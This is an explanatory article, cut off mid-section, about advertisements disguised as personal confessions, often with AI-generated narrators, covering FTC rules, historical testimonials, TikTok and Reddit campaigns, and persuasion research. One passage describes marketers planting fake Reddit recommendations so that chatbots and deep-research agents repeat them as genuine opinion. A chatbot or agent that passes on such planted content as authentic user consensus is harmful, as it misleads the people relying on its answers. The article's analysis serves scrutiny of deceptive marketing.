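# AI-written advertising disguised as personal confession

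## What a confessional advertisement is

A confessional advertisement is an advertisement presented as someone's private experience, such as a secret, a shame, a family quarrel or a recovery, so that it does not look like an advertisement. The seller is hidden or appears only as a detail in the story. Makers of patent medicines were already printing intimate letters from customers in the nineteenth century. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, voice and video on request, can now write the story and generate the narrator's face, so nobody needs to have lived the experience. An invented narrator is a storyteller who does not exist, whether a person or a machine made them up.

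A case from October 2026 has all the usual parts of a confessional advertisement. In *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, a report for the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026) examined the TikTok account WellWithHer. One of its posts is a carousel, a set of images that the viewer swipes through, beginning with a selfie of a woman weeping in bed. Harrison Dupré describes the woman as obviously AI-generated. The text across the picture is "I hid my GLP-1 from my sister for 6 months". GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, are injections that many people take to lose weight. According to the caption, the woman had been hiding the injection pens in her bag.

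The next image is a screenshot of a locked iPhone. It shows a long message from "Sis", who saw the pens on Sunday and kept quiet so that her sister would not feel judged. "I've watched you hate yourself in photos since we were teenagers," she writes, and she ends by saying how proud she is. Below her message is a notification from Enzo, a mobile app with a cartoon cat as its mascot, that reads "Time for your GLP-1 injection!" and asks the user to log the dose "to keep the streak".

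The narrator is an unnamed woman, visibly in tears. Her secret works as a headline because viewers have to swipe to find out what her sister sent. The turning point is the sister's message, which offers acceptance when the narrator expects judgement. Only then does the advertised app, Enzo, appear. Neither the line across the picture nor the sister's message mentions it. Viewers learn its name and purpose from the screenshot, which seems to include the app by accident.

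Another WellWithHer post has the same structure with a different family. An AI-generated woman cries in her office cubicle over a text from her daughter, "Emma", who has found the medicine in the fridge and writes "pls don't be embarrassed". Emma has noticed that her mother never gets in the pictures and stayed out of the pool all summer. She says her mother has been "way less tired lately" and asks for tacos after practice. The Enzo reminder appears again. The tacos make the message look real, though an ordinary copywriter would probably cut them. The remark about tiredness comes from a child, but it is close to a health claim that a company might have to defend if it made it directly. Harrison Dupré also found weeping synthetic women in TikTok marketing for AI companions and "wellness" services, so the pattern is not limited to weight loss.

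### The basic terms

Native advertising is paid content designed to resemble the unpaid content around it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, publishes a guide to it for businesses. One example in the guide is an article in an online fitness magazine, "Running Gear Up: Mistakes to Avoid", which looks like the magazine's other articles and recommends the advertiser's shoes among its training tips. FTC staff explain that the resemblance matters because people who know something is an advertisement may choose not to open it, and may give its content less weight if they do. Much of the unpaid content on TikTok is people talking about their lives, and native advertising there looks like that.

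The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion, belief, finding or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The FTC treats testimonials, or customers' accounts of a product, the same way. In one of its examples, an actor in an infomercial says a fitness machine is the easiest to use that they have ever tried. The line is an endorsement even if the actor is reading from a script, because viewers will probably take it for a personal view.

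The FTC's definition can also include people who do not exist, since an endorser "could be or appear to be" an individual, a group or an institution. But the FTC finds no endorsement when two unidentified shoppers in a television commercial chat about how clean a detergent gets their clothes, because the scene is obviously fictional. The weeping woman is different because viewers may believe she is real.

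A material connection is a link between the speaker and the seller that would affect how much weight the audience gives the story. Payment is the most obvious kind, but the FTC also counts free or discounted goods, a business or family relationship, early access to a product, and the chance of winning a prize or appearing on television. The FTC's example closest to a confession is a tennis player on a talk show who credits the best months of a career to laser eye surgery, names the clinic, and talks about being able to drive at night without glasses. The player does not mention having a contract with the clinic that includes payment for speaking publicly about the operation. Even if everything the player says about the surgery is true, viewers don't know about the contract, which would change how they judge the story.

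A personal story is not a confessional advertisement if the speaker's interest is plainly visible. In an essay for the health-business site MedCity News, Beckett (2026) argues that GLP-1 patients need better support, and tells how she lost more than 90 pounds and has kept the weight off for over a year. A note under the essay identifies her as the founder and chief executive of Shotsy, an app for tracking GLP-1 use, so readers who reach the end learn that she has a large stake in the subject.

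User-generated content, or UGC, means posts by ordinary users, but marketers also use the term for paid posts that imitate them. Some posts fall between the two. The FTC describes one programme whose members review free products from various manufacturers, and another in which a college student earns points for each post about an advertiser's goods and exchanges the points for concert tickets or electronics. These are real users writing their own posts, but they have a material connection to the company, and the look of the posts doesn't reveal it.

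### Three separate questions

Calling the WellWithHer post "fake" could mean three things: that a seller paid for the story or has some other material connection to it, that the narrator isn't real, or that a machine wrote the text or made the pictures, voice or video. Harrison Dupré reports that the posts market an app, that the woman does not exist, and that software made her image, though a person could have typed the sister's message.

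The answers can vary independently, as four other stories show. Three of those stories differ from the WellWithHer post on only one point.

Some AI-generated confessions have no seller and ask viewers for a reaction, not a purchase. *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments That Make It Clear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes "Issy Dexan", an AI-generated gymnast in Facebook videos who apologises for disturbing the viewer, says she is "just a dumb little five foot three gymnast", and asks for a heart in the comments. Well over 100 men responded. *Meta Won't Say If It Violates Its Policies to Upload AI-Generated Videos* (Wilkins, 2026) describes bleaker videos in which sobbing AI-generated children beg for likes and follows so that the police will not arrest them. Whoever runs such accounts presumably wants something from the attention.

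The narrator of a confessional advertisement can be a real person. KFF Health News' *Social Media Is Fueling Enthusiasm for New Weight Loss Drugs* describes Samantha Klecyngier, a mother of two from the Chicago area who lost at least 58 pounds after starting on the drug Mounjaro. She had heard of both the drug and her telemedicine programme, Sequence, on TikTok, and she now officially promotes the company there. If another patient with the same arrangement and an equally true story gave her notes to a chatbot, asked for a one-minute script, and read it to the camera, the result would be a paid advertisement that told a real person's true story in words written by a machine.

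A confessional advertisement with an invented narrator can also be written without AI. In 1927 the U.S. School of Music, a correspondence school, ran an advertisement in the film magazine *Screenland* in the voice of someone who had learned to play in secret and then astonished a room full of friends. A human wrote it, and the narrator was almost certainly invented.

The remaining story reverses all three answers. In an example from the FTC's guides, a dog owner buys a new, more expensive brand of dog food with their own money and posts that the dog's fur has become softer and shinier. The post resembles many paid posts, but it is only a personal account.

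| Story | Paid for? | Narrator real? | Machine-made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WellWithHer and Enzo | Yes, as reported | No | Image yes, wording unknown |
| "Issy Dexan" | No product in view | No | Yes |
| Patient with a chatbot script (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Wording yes |
| Piano student, 1927 | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |
| Dog owner (FTC example) | No | Yes | No |

Some cases are hard to classify. Harrison Dupré reported in *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked “Before-and-After” Photos* that MEDVi, an online seller of GLP-1 drugs, took photographs of real people, altered them with AI and falsely presented the people as its patients.

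One notice also cannot replace another, because each answers a different one of the three questions. An ad disclosure is a notice that content is paid for or that the speaker has a connection to the seller. An AI label is a notice that software made or altered the text, image, voice or video. With only an AI label, the WellWithHer post would still be a disguised advertisement. If the patient with the chatbot script added an honest ad disclosure, viewers would know what they most need to know about her, but not who wrote her lines. A notice can also cover the narrator. In an FTC example, a commercial for a smartphone app discloses, aloud and on screen, that the apparent customers are actors.

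### The form before generative AI

The Lydia E. Pinkham Medicine Company, in business from 1875 to 1968, sold a Vegetable Compound to American women for menstrual and menopausal complaints. Engelman's *Dear Mrs. Pinkham* studied its advertisements, letters and records from 1890 to 1935, and found that the company combined dramatic testimonials from loyal customers with personal correspondence with possible buyers. The effect was to "blur the line between commerce and friendship". Time magazine gave an example from the letters, which the founder's granddaughter edited and published. Mrs. Ed Daugherty, of 1308 Orchard Avenue in Muscatine, Iowa, was on her eleventh bottle, and her street address was about as much proof as print could offer that the narrator was real.

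Long after Lydia Pinkham's death, her company's advertisements still invited women to write to "Mrs. Pinkham" for advice, according to the Denver Public Library's history of the firm. In the early 1900s the *Ladies' Home Journal*, which opposed patent medicines, exposed the practice by printing a photograph of her tombstone.

In *The Great American Fraud*, written for *Collier's Weekly*, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams (1905) examined the patent-medicine trade as a whole. He conceded that many of the printed testimonials were genuine but objected that they came from a skewed sample. Most sick people recover anyway, and some of them credit the medicine and write a grateful letter, while those who die despite taking it write nothing, so a sincere story from a real person can still mislead.

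Adams also reported that an agent for Paine's Celery Compound brought a Chicago newspaper a full-page advertisement with blank spaces in the middle, and promised to place it if the paper could supply strong testimonials from local politicians. Reporters collected them, with photographs. Several of the politicians later admitted that they had never tasted the product and had signed because they enjoyed seeing themselves in print as prominent citizens. So for the narrator question, the person must both exist and have had the experience.

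Sellers could also disguise advertisements as articles, now called advertorials, and Adams describes an early example. A medical journal received an article signed by a physician announcing a startling new drug, and declined it on learning that the drug was a commercial brand. The article came back with an offer to pay advertising rates if the editor would run it as editorial matter. The journal refused again. The piece then appeared at the same time in more than twenty other medical publications, as an ordinary article.

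Seven years later, Congress passed the Post Office Appropriation Act of August 24, 1912, which required newspapers and magazines to mark as "advertisement" any editorial or other reading matter that someone had paid for, with money or anything else of value. An editor or publisher who failed to do so faced a fine of $50 to $500. New York newspaper publishers sued, arguing that the law had nothing to do with carrying the mail and was an attempt "to regulate journalism". In 1913 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it as a condition of second-class postage, the cheap rate for periodicals, on which the government said it lost seventy million dollars a year. The decision was unanimous, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lewis Publishing Company v. Morgan*.

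In a notice preserved in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Advertising*, one editor called the rule "a lot of bunk" and said that no honest publication needed a law to make it label advertisements. The editor promised to label any advertisement that did not look like one, which is a fair definition of native advertising. The rule covered only payment, so a paid letter from an imaginary invalid complied as long as it carried the required label at the top.

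By the 1920s copywriters had a formula for first-person stories. In 1926 John Caples, a year into the job, wrote "They laughed when I sat down at the piano" for the U.S. School of Music. The guests ridicule the narrator, who has taken only a few months of lessons by mail, but applaud when he plays. David Aaker, writing for the consultancy Prophet, places it among the most admired print advertisements of the century and says it also brought in a lot of customers.

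The U.S. School of Music reused the plot with new characters. In Picture Play Magazine (1926), the narrator could not afford a private teacher and envied Laura at the piano. In a later issue, he is Jack, a footballer at a party that is getting dull, whose friends tell him that he "can't tackle a piano" just before he plays "St. Louis Blues". The *Screenland* narrator of 1927 had kept the lessons quiet: "I decided to keep it a secret". The friends gasp and ask who the teacher was, and only then does the narrator mention the school. WellWithHer uses almost the same sequence and also introduces the product late. Its sister and daughter could be replaced with other characters as easily as Laura and Jack. According to the Creative Hall of Fame's *John Caples*, Caples went on to pioneer copy testing, the practice of comparing versions of an advertisement to see which works best.

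All of these sellers needed a publisher to reach the public. Social media removed that need because the narrator could bring her own audience, and sellers began to pay influencers, people with a following online, to mention products in their posts. The FTC also broadened its definition of an endorsement. Wording it proposed in November 2008 covered any "advertising message", while the 2023 guides cover an "advertising, marketing, or promotional message" and list tags in social media posts among the things that can be endorsements. The 1912 rule, now in the U.S. Code as *Editorials and Other Matter as “Advertisements”*, was still in force in April 2026, but it still applies only to editors and publishers of periodicals sent as second-class mail, so it does not cover TikTok. An account such as WellWithHer uses the influencer's format without an influencer.

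### The order of work

Moderators, regulators, journalists and lawyers who have to judge one of these stories will get further if they study the form before the text itself. They can better work out where the product is likely to be hidden if they know how sellers produce such stories, in what numbers, and why personal accounts persuade. It also helps to know how seldom readers recognise a paid story, because the FTC's definitions depend on what an audience is likely to believe.

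The law comes next, before any detective work, because it determines which facts are worth finding. The investigator can then test whether a machine wrote the story, which requires little more than the text and images but settles only one of the three questions. Evidence of the sponsor is usually outside the post, in whatever connects the account to the company that gains from it, and takes longer to find. That search should not wait for certainty about the author. FTC staff regard an advertisement with a misleading format as deceptive even when everything it claims about the product is true, so an investigator who knows that the post was paid for and probably machine-written may already have enough to act on, even if the narrator is still unknown.

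## How the stories are produced and how many there are

Investigators rarely see a seller order a confessional advertisement, so they compare posts, trace the people who appear in them and get marketers to talk. The campaign they have described most fully relied on hired people, so it helps show how much of the job existed before AI changed parts of it.

### The Tea campaign

Tea is a dating safety app for women. In July 2025 a data breach exposed tens of thousands of its images, including selfies and photo IDs. Users lost trust, Apple's App Store dropped the app, and growth stalled. The company then tried to recover with a new website and Android app, while hundreds of videos appeared on TikTok in which women told how Tea had helped them catch a cheating partner or avoid a man with a criminal record. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, traced the campaign in 2026.

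In one video, a woman lies in bed shaking her head while the camera turns to a man who seems to be doing chores in the kitchen. The on-screen text begins, "This was my perfect husband." It describes breakfasts in bed, soup he cooked when she was sick, travel and diamonds, and then her discovery today that he has had a mistress for three years. The caption names the app, Tea: "I thought I knew everything about my marriage. Tea showed me the truth."

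That account posted close to 300 videos in roughly eight months and collected over 60 million views, or about 200,000 per video. In most of them, the same woman tells the same story of betrayal by a husband, fiancé or boyfriend, and she keeps announcing that she will leave him "tomorrow". Indicator identified her as a professional social media creator in Miami, whose online portfolio includes sample videos with the same man and children. The couple appear to still be together, though she did not answer Indicator's messages. She is a real person giving what is probably a false testimonial, as the Chicago politicians did when they praised Paine's Celery Compound without tasting it.

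At least a dozen accounts existed only to promote Tea. None of the accounts Indicator reviewed used TikTok's "Paid promotion" label, and none of the videos mentioned payment. Neither Tea nor the FTC responded to Indicator's questions. TikTok replied that it was reviewing the material and enforcing its rules. Several accounts in this and similar campaigns then lost most or all of their videos, but Indicator could not tell whether TikTok, the companies or the creators had removed them.

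Indicator calls the method industrialised UGC (user-generated content). A company recruits a handful to several dozen creators, has them open new accounts, and pays them to post hundreds or thousands of videos and slideshows, so that TikTok's recommendation system shows some of them to people who don't follow the accounts. One marketer who sells this work said in a webinar that the posts should feel authentic and that "normal TikTok users" cannot really tell the difference.

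### From brief to repetition

In August 2026, Olivia Moore, who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used AI to create a 19-year-old called Janie as an experiment. Her videos showed Janie going through sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama, an event that draws a large TikTok audience every summer. *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* (Moore, 2026) describes how she did it. Making the videos took much the same work as making confessional advertisements, although Janie had nothing to sell. They included a crying selfie in which Janie implied that every sorority had rejected her.

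The work starts with a brief that sets the product, the audience and the kind of trouble the narrator will have. AI has changed this step least. Moore picked her setting because thousands of people, most of them adult women, follow recruitment closely, and someone behind WellWithHer presumably decided that shame in front of a sister or daughter would suit people who take weight-loss drugs.

The next step is a script, and marketers tend to reuse one that works. In GreenFlux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered*, a software developer collected Reddit posts praising UI Bakery, a product for building internal business software. Each narrator had a long-running frustration at work, explained what could go wrong, tried a competitor that fell short, and discovered UI Bakery. The posts closed with a friendly question such as "Curious how others handle this". Even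 in a forum about office software, the posts described small personal struggles, with lines like "I didn't want to be the bottleneck".

The developer asked ChatGPT to find that shared plot, and a chatbot asked to do that will probably find one in any handful of posts. The account histories are better evidence. The accounts were mostly three to six months old and had posted little except cat pictures and British memes before they began posting about UI Bakery. The developer did not accuse the company, since a contractor or a single employee could have run the campaign. Nothing in the posts proves that a machine wrote them.

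A hired creator supplies the narrator's face, voice and home, and in the Tea videos a man and children as well. Moore instead made her narrator, Janie, with AI, starting from a single ChatGPT image. The first version was a classically beautiful blonde, so she asked for others until she got a girl with short frizzy hair and big glasses who would stand out. She then used ChatGPT to help write instructions for the video models, covering what Janie said and how she moved. Moore had tried the same thing in 2025 with a character named Tinsley, whose face and voice changed from one video to the next. Tinsley still lasted for 28 videos, and almost 90,000 people watched Moore reveal that the character was AI. Janie's face and voice stayed the same, and a serial like the Miami woman's would need that consistency for viewers to believe in its narrator.

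Some producers combine the two methods. Indicator found marketers paying people overseas to record facial reactions and short clips, which go into posts alongside other material. The people shown are real but may know nothing about the stories in the posts.

The Tea creators opened new accounts to post their stories, and larger operators keep stocks of accounts. In New York's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026), Joe Lim describes Floodify, a company he ran for three years whose clients, he says, included all the major record labels. By his figures, Floodify operated 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak, and on a typical day it posted 50,000 videos in the style of ordinary users on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X.

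Posting in such quantities also lets a company test its stories. John Caples had to buy space for each version of an advertisement before he could compare them, but a company with a dozen accounts can post many versions, see which ones TikTok's system spreads, and make more of those. With AI, a producer can also change a story while it is running. When Janie's viewers objected to her apparent rejection, Moore quickly posted an apology in which Janie thanked the organisers for a second chance.

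The last step is repetition. The Miami creator had to perform each new betrayal, though she never had to resolve one, while WellWithHer needed only a new picture and text message for each family.

### Invented customers

The AI-generated personalities people have heard of are mostly celebrities. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, defines an AI influencer as a computer-generated persona that posts, gathers followers and endorses brands as a human creator would. The best known is Lil Miquela, whom the company Brud launched in 2016 and who has fronted campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada. *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026) puts her Instagram following at 2.5 million. Another, Aitana Lopez, is described in her Instagram biography as the first AI influencer ever created. According to TimesLIVE's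 *AI-generated influencers are here and they look real* (2025), some brands like these characters because they do not age, misbehave or charge appearance fees.

Lil Miquela's followers can easily find out that she is computer-generated, and that is much of her appeal. A confessional advertisement instead needs a character who seems like an ordinary person, someone nobody would think to look up. According to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026), a Guardian investigation in June 2026 found brands promoting products on social media through AI-generated influencers, many of whom posed as ordinary customers. The Guardian described AI-generated people giving wedding testimonials and appearing in unboxing videos, in which buyers open new purchases on camera.

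Brands had also made the people who produced the videos sign non-disclosure agreements. OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in a public database of AI incidents, reports the same agreements and places the brands in the UK. In the Tea case, Indicator could recognise the Miami creator in her own portfolio. Investigators can't use that method here, because an AI-generated bride has no portfolio and the person who made her has agreed not to discuss the work.

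The same thing is happening in paid Facebook advertisements in Denmark. Juul (2026), in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Illegal on several levels"), reported for the fact-checking organisation TjekDet that computer-generated people were posing as happy customers and recommending companies' services in invented reviews. TjekDet had often seen foreign scam operations do this, but in November 2026 it reported that legitimate Danish companies were doing it too. It showed three examples to Forbrugerrådet Tænk, the Danish consumer council, which judged all three misleading.

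The companies said in their defence that outside agencies had made and distributed the advertisements. That may well be true, and it matters for tracing responsibility, because the firm that profits from a story may never have read it. It also suggests that some ordinary marketing suppliers with respectable clients now invent customers too.

The Danish advertisements use fake customers, but anyone can establish that a company paid for them. TjekDet found its examples in Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In the Tea videos, viewers see a real woman but cannot see the payment.

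### Stories for chatbots to repeat

On Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums called subreddits, marketers now plant personal recommendations for chatbots as well as human readers. OpenAI and Google's owner, Alphabet, pay for access to Reddit's discussions, and their chatbots draw on them when people ask what to buy. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, marketers want chatbots to repeat their posts as genuine opinion. They call the wider practice generative engine optimisation, or GEO. It can be harmless, as when a company publishes a useful page and hopes that a chatbot will find it, but it can also involve inventing a customer.

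The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* begins with a typical comment. Someone in a skincare forum asked if anybody had tried a particular acne spray. One user apologised for not having tried it, then mentioned a similar spray from another company and added "I've honestly really liked it". The apology makes the recommendation sound modest and unplanned. A satisfied customer could have written the same words, so the comment alone doesn't show who was behind it. ReddVisible, a marketing newsletter, describes a more elaborate version in which the question is also staged. Someone asks how everybody tracks their skincare routine, in the words a person might type into ChatGPT, and several casual, self-mocking replies name the same product.

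In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described ReplyGuy, a service that found suitable conversations and posted AI-written comments mentioning a client's product. The aim then was to appear in Google results, where Reddit threads ranked highly. Chatbots have since given advertisers another reason to post on Reddit. AI search tools cite it more than any other site, in 11.3% of answers from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*. That figure comes from Semrush, which sells software to companies that want to be easier to find online.

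People disagree about how well the planting works. In a Cornell University study covered by 404 Media, Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov found that posts on sites open to the public can steer the output of deep-research agents, which are AI tools that search the web and write up what they find. A Reddit spokesperson told AdExchanger (2026) that "there is no guarantee" of Reddit content reaching chatbots, and questioned the legitimacy of any firm that claims otherwise.

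Both can be right, since an attack may work in tests even if an agency can't promise it to a client. The only commercial result attributed to a named person is consistent with this. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM sells this kind of visibility, told reporters that ChatGPT had used some of its Reddit posts within a day. Reddit later removed them, according to Media Marketing's *Reddit’s problem is no longer ordinary spam, but marketing written for chatbots* (2026). Reddit and Ahmed each have a commercial reason for their view. Investors seem to agree with the marketers, at least about demand, since Profound, which sells tools for monitoring and improving a brand's presence in chatbot answers, reached a valuation of more than $1 billion in February 2026.

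A person who reads the original comment can at least look through the account's history, but someone who gets the recommendation from a chatbot may see only that Reddit users like the product.

### What AI makes cheap

Moore estimated that she spent $100 on credits and thirty minutes a day on Janie. She made 20 videos, so the credits cost $5 per video. If the project took ten days and her time was worth $30 an hour, labour added $150, bringing the total to $12.50 per video. A human creator would have to provide their face, home, performance and editing at that price to compete on cost.

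Better tools cost more. Moore priced the model she regarded as the current standard for humanlike video at $2 to $5 for an eight-second clip. A one-minute confession would need eight clips, costing $16 to $40, or more if some had to be redone. A carousel like WellWithHer's probably costs much less because it needs only a few still images and some text. Moore's figures come from one short trial by a skilled user, and her employer invests in AI companies, which gain if readers think such content is cheap and easy to make.

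Further versions of a story cost even less than the first because the producer already has the character and the plot. Translation is also cheap. Foreign swindlers once had little reason to hire Danish actors and copywriters, because only about six million people speak Danish. The foreign operations that TjekDet follows now reach Danes with AI-generated people and invented stories.

Getting people to watch the videos is harder than making them. Janie had 1,300 followers after a week, and her videos averaged tens of thousands of views, with almost 100,000 for the first. Her average was far below the Miami creator's, even though her videos drew on public interest in a national event. The comparison is rough because Indicator studied an account that had succeeded, and the Tea campaign may have included others that hardly anyone saw.

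Janie's viewers also noticed that she was AI-generated. About 30% of the comments on her first video said so, and by the second day Reddit users were pointing out that her dresser had three drawers in one video and four in another, and that the lettering on her T-shirt was gibberish. Many of these viewers kept watching anyway and became more involved in the story, which Moore takes as a sign that people can enjoy a character they know to be artificial. An advertiser could not rely on the same reaction, because a fictional patient's weight loss is no evidence that a medicine works.

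Usable accounts are scarce because platforms close them. 404 Media found that Reddit had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder presented as examples of his service. It also found a YouTuber recommending that people buy old Reddit accounts with a good reputation, which suggests that new accounts work less well.

TikTok enforced its rules erratically. Moore broke them by leaving all 20 of Janie's videos unmarked, but TikTok labelled only eight as AI-generated, with no visible effect on their views. It warned Moore only once, telling her to declare a paid partnership after Janie thanked The Skirt Shop, a sponsor Moore had made up. Meanwhile, at least a dozen accounts were promoting a real app with no label at all.

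Marketers depend most on readers' trust in a forum, which they cannot create themselves and which their posts wear away. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026), the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental health treatments, describe a flood of covert posts from companies that sell peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators believed the companies were writing for chatbots, and they banned all new posts on both subjects, so honest users could no longer describe their own treatment there. According to ReddVisible, Dan, a moderator of the weight-loss forum r/loseit, keeps a list of offending brands and filters out any post that names one.

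### What the counts measure

Nobody has published a count of confessional advertisements. The figures journalists quote measure related things, and some come from companies with a commercial interest.

The most quoted figure comes from Reddit, which reported on its website in July 2026 that its automated systems had caught roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments a day during the first three months of the year. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, they also blocked 23 million views of spam a day and cancelled close to two million inauthentic votes. The count of posts and comments covers only what the software caught, so it rises when the software improves, even if marketers post no more than before. Reddit itself attributes the figure to better tools, not necessarily to more spam. The count also seems to leave out removals by volunteer moderators, who accounted for more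 than 52% of the posts and comments removed in the second half of 2025.

Spam also includes repetitive links and crude promotion along with invented personal stories, and Reddit doesn't say how many of the 25,000 are of each kind. Its earlier statistics suggest that the subtler kind is a small part of what it removes. In figures 404 Media reported in 2024, spam made up two-thirds of all removals and "content manipulation", a separate category, made up 2.7%.

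Reddit also announced that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but news reports disagree about the period used for comparison. Engadget gives it as the previous three months, while Media Marketing and EMARKETER give it as the same quarter a year earlier. Neither comparison shows whether disguised stories have become more common, because exposure to spam can fall while the best-disguised stories go undetected.

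The other widely quoted figure concerns Facebook and Instagram. Resemble AI, a Californian company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, searched Meta's Ad Library in September 2026 for 509 companies in 26 industries. It ran the 37,768 images and videos it found through its own detector, which flagged 3,379 of them, or 8.9%, as made or altered by AI. Only two of the 3,379 appeared in advertisements whose wording mentioned AI. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, examined how the company built the study.

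Everything in the Ad Library is an advertisement, so the study does not cover stories that pose as unpaid posts. WellWithHer's carousel and the Tea videos would fall outside such a study even if they had appeared on Instagram. Resemble AI also did not count confessions. Of the flagged files that it classified, 70% looked like real photographs or footage and 46% showed a person. Some imitated clips that a customer might shoot on a phone, which is the group closest to a confession, but the total also includes images such as a sofa in an AI-generated living room. Searches for a brand's name returned retailers, affiliates and scam pages as well. Resemble AI separated these from the brands' own pages, and its figures for brands are based on 28,463 files from 389 companies.

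The company describes its results as minimums, partly because it checked sound only in a smaller collection of betting and crypto advertisements, where it identified 62 of the 142 fakes by sound alone. The results could also be too high. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 would be mistakes, and nobody would expect a genuine photograph to carry a notice about AI.

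Even if half of the flagged files were genuine, two disclosure notices among the remaining 1,700 or so would still be almost none. The count covers only the advertisers' own wording, however, not any labels that Meta may have added.

Other estimates are less rigorous. Lim, who used to sell disguised advertising, told New York magazine that 90% of what people see on the internet is advertising in disguise, but that is only his impression. A moderator of r/AmItheAsshole, a forum with 24 million members where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, believes that AI may have written or edited up to half of the submissions, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures. Most of the posts in her guess may not be advertising, and some may be true accounts that the narrator asked a chatbot to tidy up. Tech Brew concludes that no reliable estimate of AI-written content exists for Reddit as a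 whole.

Indicator's own total comes closest to measuring these stories. It examined more than half a dozen large user-generated content campaigns, which together earned more than 2 billion views in about a year, mostly on TikTok. The videos were advertisements disguised as personal posts, though some offered productivity tips rather than secrets. The number of viewers was far smaller than the number of views, since one person may have watched hundreds of the videos. The total shows that a few companies can reach a great many people with such stories. Because Indicator chose campaigns that were already large, it doesn't show what share of the stories on TikTok are disguised advertisements.

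That share is the base rate, the proportion of examined items that are what the examiner is looking for. Moderators have no measured base rate for ordinary first-person posts, and it must vary a great deal from place to place. A glowing account of a peptide supplier on r/biohackers in the spring of 2026 was probably much more likely to be planted than a complaint about a wedding seating plan that mentioned no product.

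## Why a personal story persuades, and whether AI writes it as well as people do

Two theories help explain why a seller might choose a confession over an ordinary advertisement. According to narrative transportation theory, people absorbed in a story raise fewer objections to it. Under the persuasion knowledge model, people start to resist when they recognise a selling attempt, so a disguised advertisement may avoid that resistance. Researchers have tested both theories many times, and most of the effects they found are small or moderate.

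### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation is the experience of being lost in a story. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) described it as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all centre on the story's events. They built on Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and returns somewhat changed.

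They proposed three ways this could change someone's opinions. Absorbed readers may be less able to think of objections, or less willing to interrupt the story to do so. Someone swiping through WellWithHer's carousel to see whether the sister is angry is probably not wondering why an app's name is on the same screen. Events that readers picture vividly can also feel like direct experience, from which people form strong attitudes. Finally, readers become attached to the main character, whose beliefs then carry more weight.

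Green and Brock tested the theory with "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Readers rated their absorption on 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended." In an experiment with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and thought better of its protagonists. In another, with 69 people, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the text. These results could mean that some people are both easily absorbed and easily persuaded. In the last experiment, with 258 people and a different story, the researchers used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and agreement with the story fell too.

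*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 76 articles, found that it made little difference whether readers believed a story was fact or fiction. Whether the story is lifelike seems to matter more. Lifelike stories absorbed people more, with a correlation of .27 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and so did plots that were easy to imagine (.29). An invented narrator therefore doesn't much weaken an advertisement if the details are good, and the tacos in Emma's message may help the advertisement more than a real daughter would. But a reader who learns that a story is fiction still doesn't know that somebody is using it to sell something.

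The same meta-analysis found that absorption in a story correlated with stronger feelings about it (.57), more favourable attitudes (.44) and firmer intentions to act as it suggested (.31). More absorbed people also thought less critically, but this correlation was weaker (−.20), so absorption accounts for only about 4% of the differences in critical thinking. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that people may examine a story more carefully when it concerns their own lives. If that is right, a woman who already takes a GLP-1 drug may view an ad about one more critically than other viewers do, although she is the customer Enzo wants.

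These correlations don't show that a story works better than a plain message. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared the two. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterward, and by 0.16 between one day and six months later. A difference of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen person who received the story would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who received the plain message about 54 times in 100.

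Stories had more effect on attitudes and intentions, and on behaviour in the four studies that measured it, but they had no clear advantage in changing beliefs. Absorption in the story explained very little of the immediate advantage, though only about half of the studies measured it. All but two of the studies dealt with health, so they help in judging weight-loss stories, though public-health messages differ from sales pitches. An advantage this small could still be worth having for an account like the Miami creator's, whose videos averaged 200,000 views.

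### Recognising the seller

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories had ignored how much ordinary people know about marketing. People learn over their lives what advertisers want and which tactics they use, and they draw on that knowledge when they notice someone trying to persuade them.

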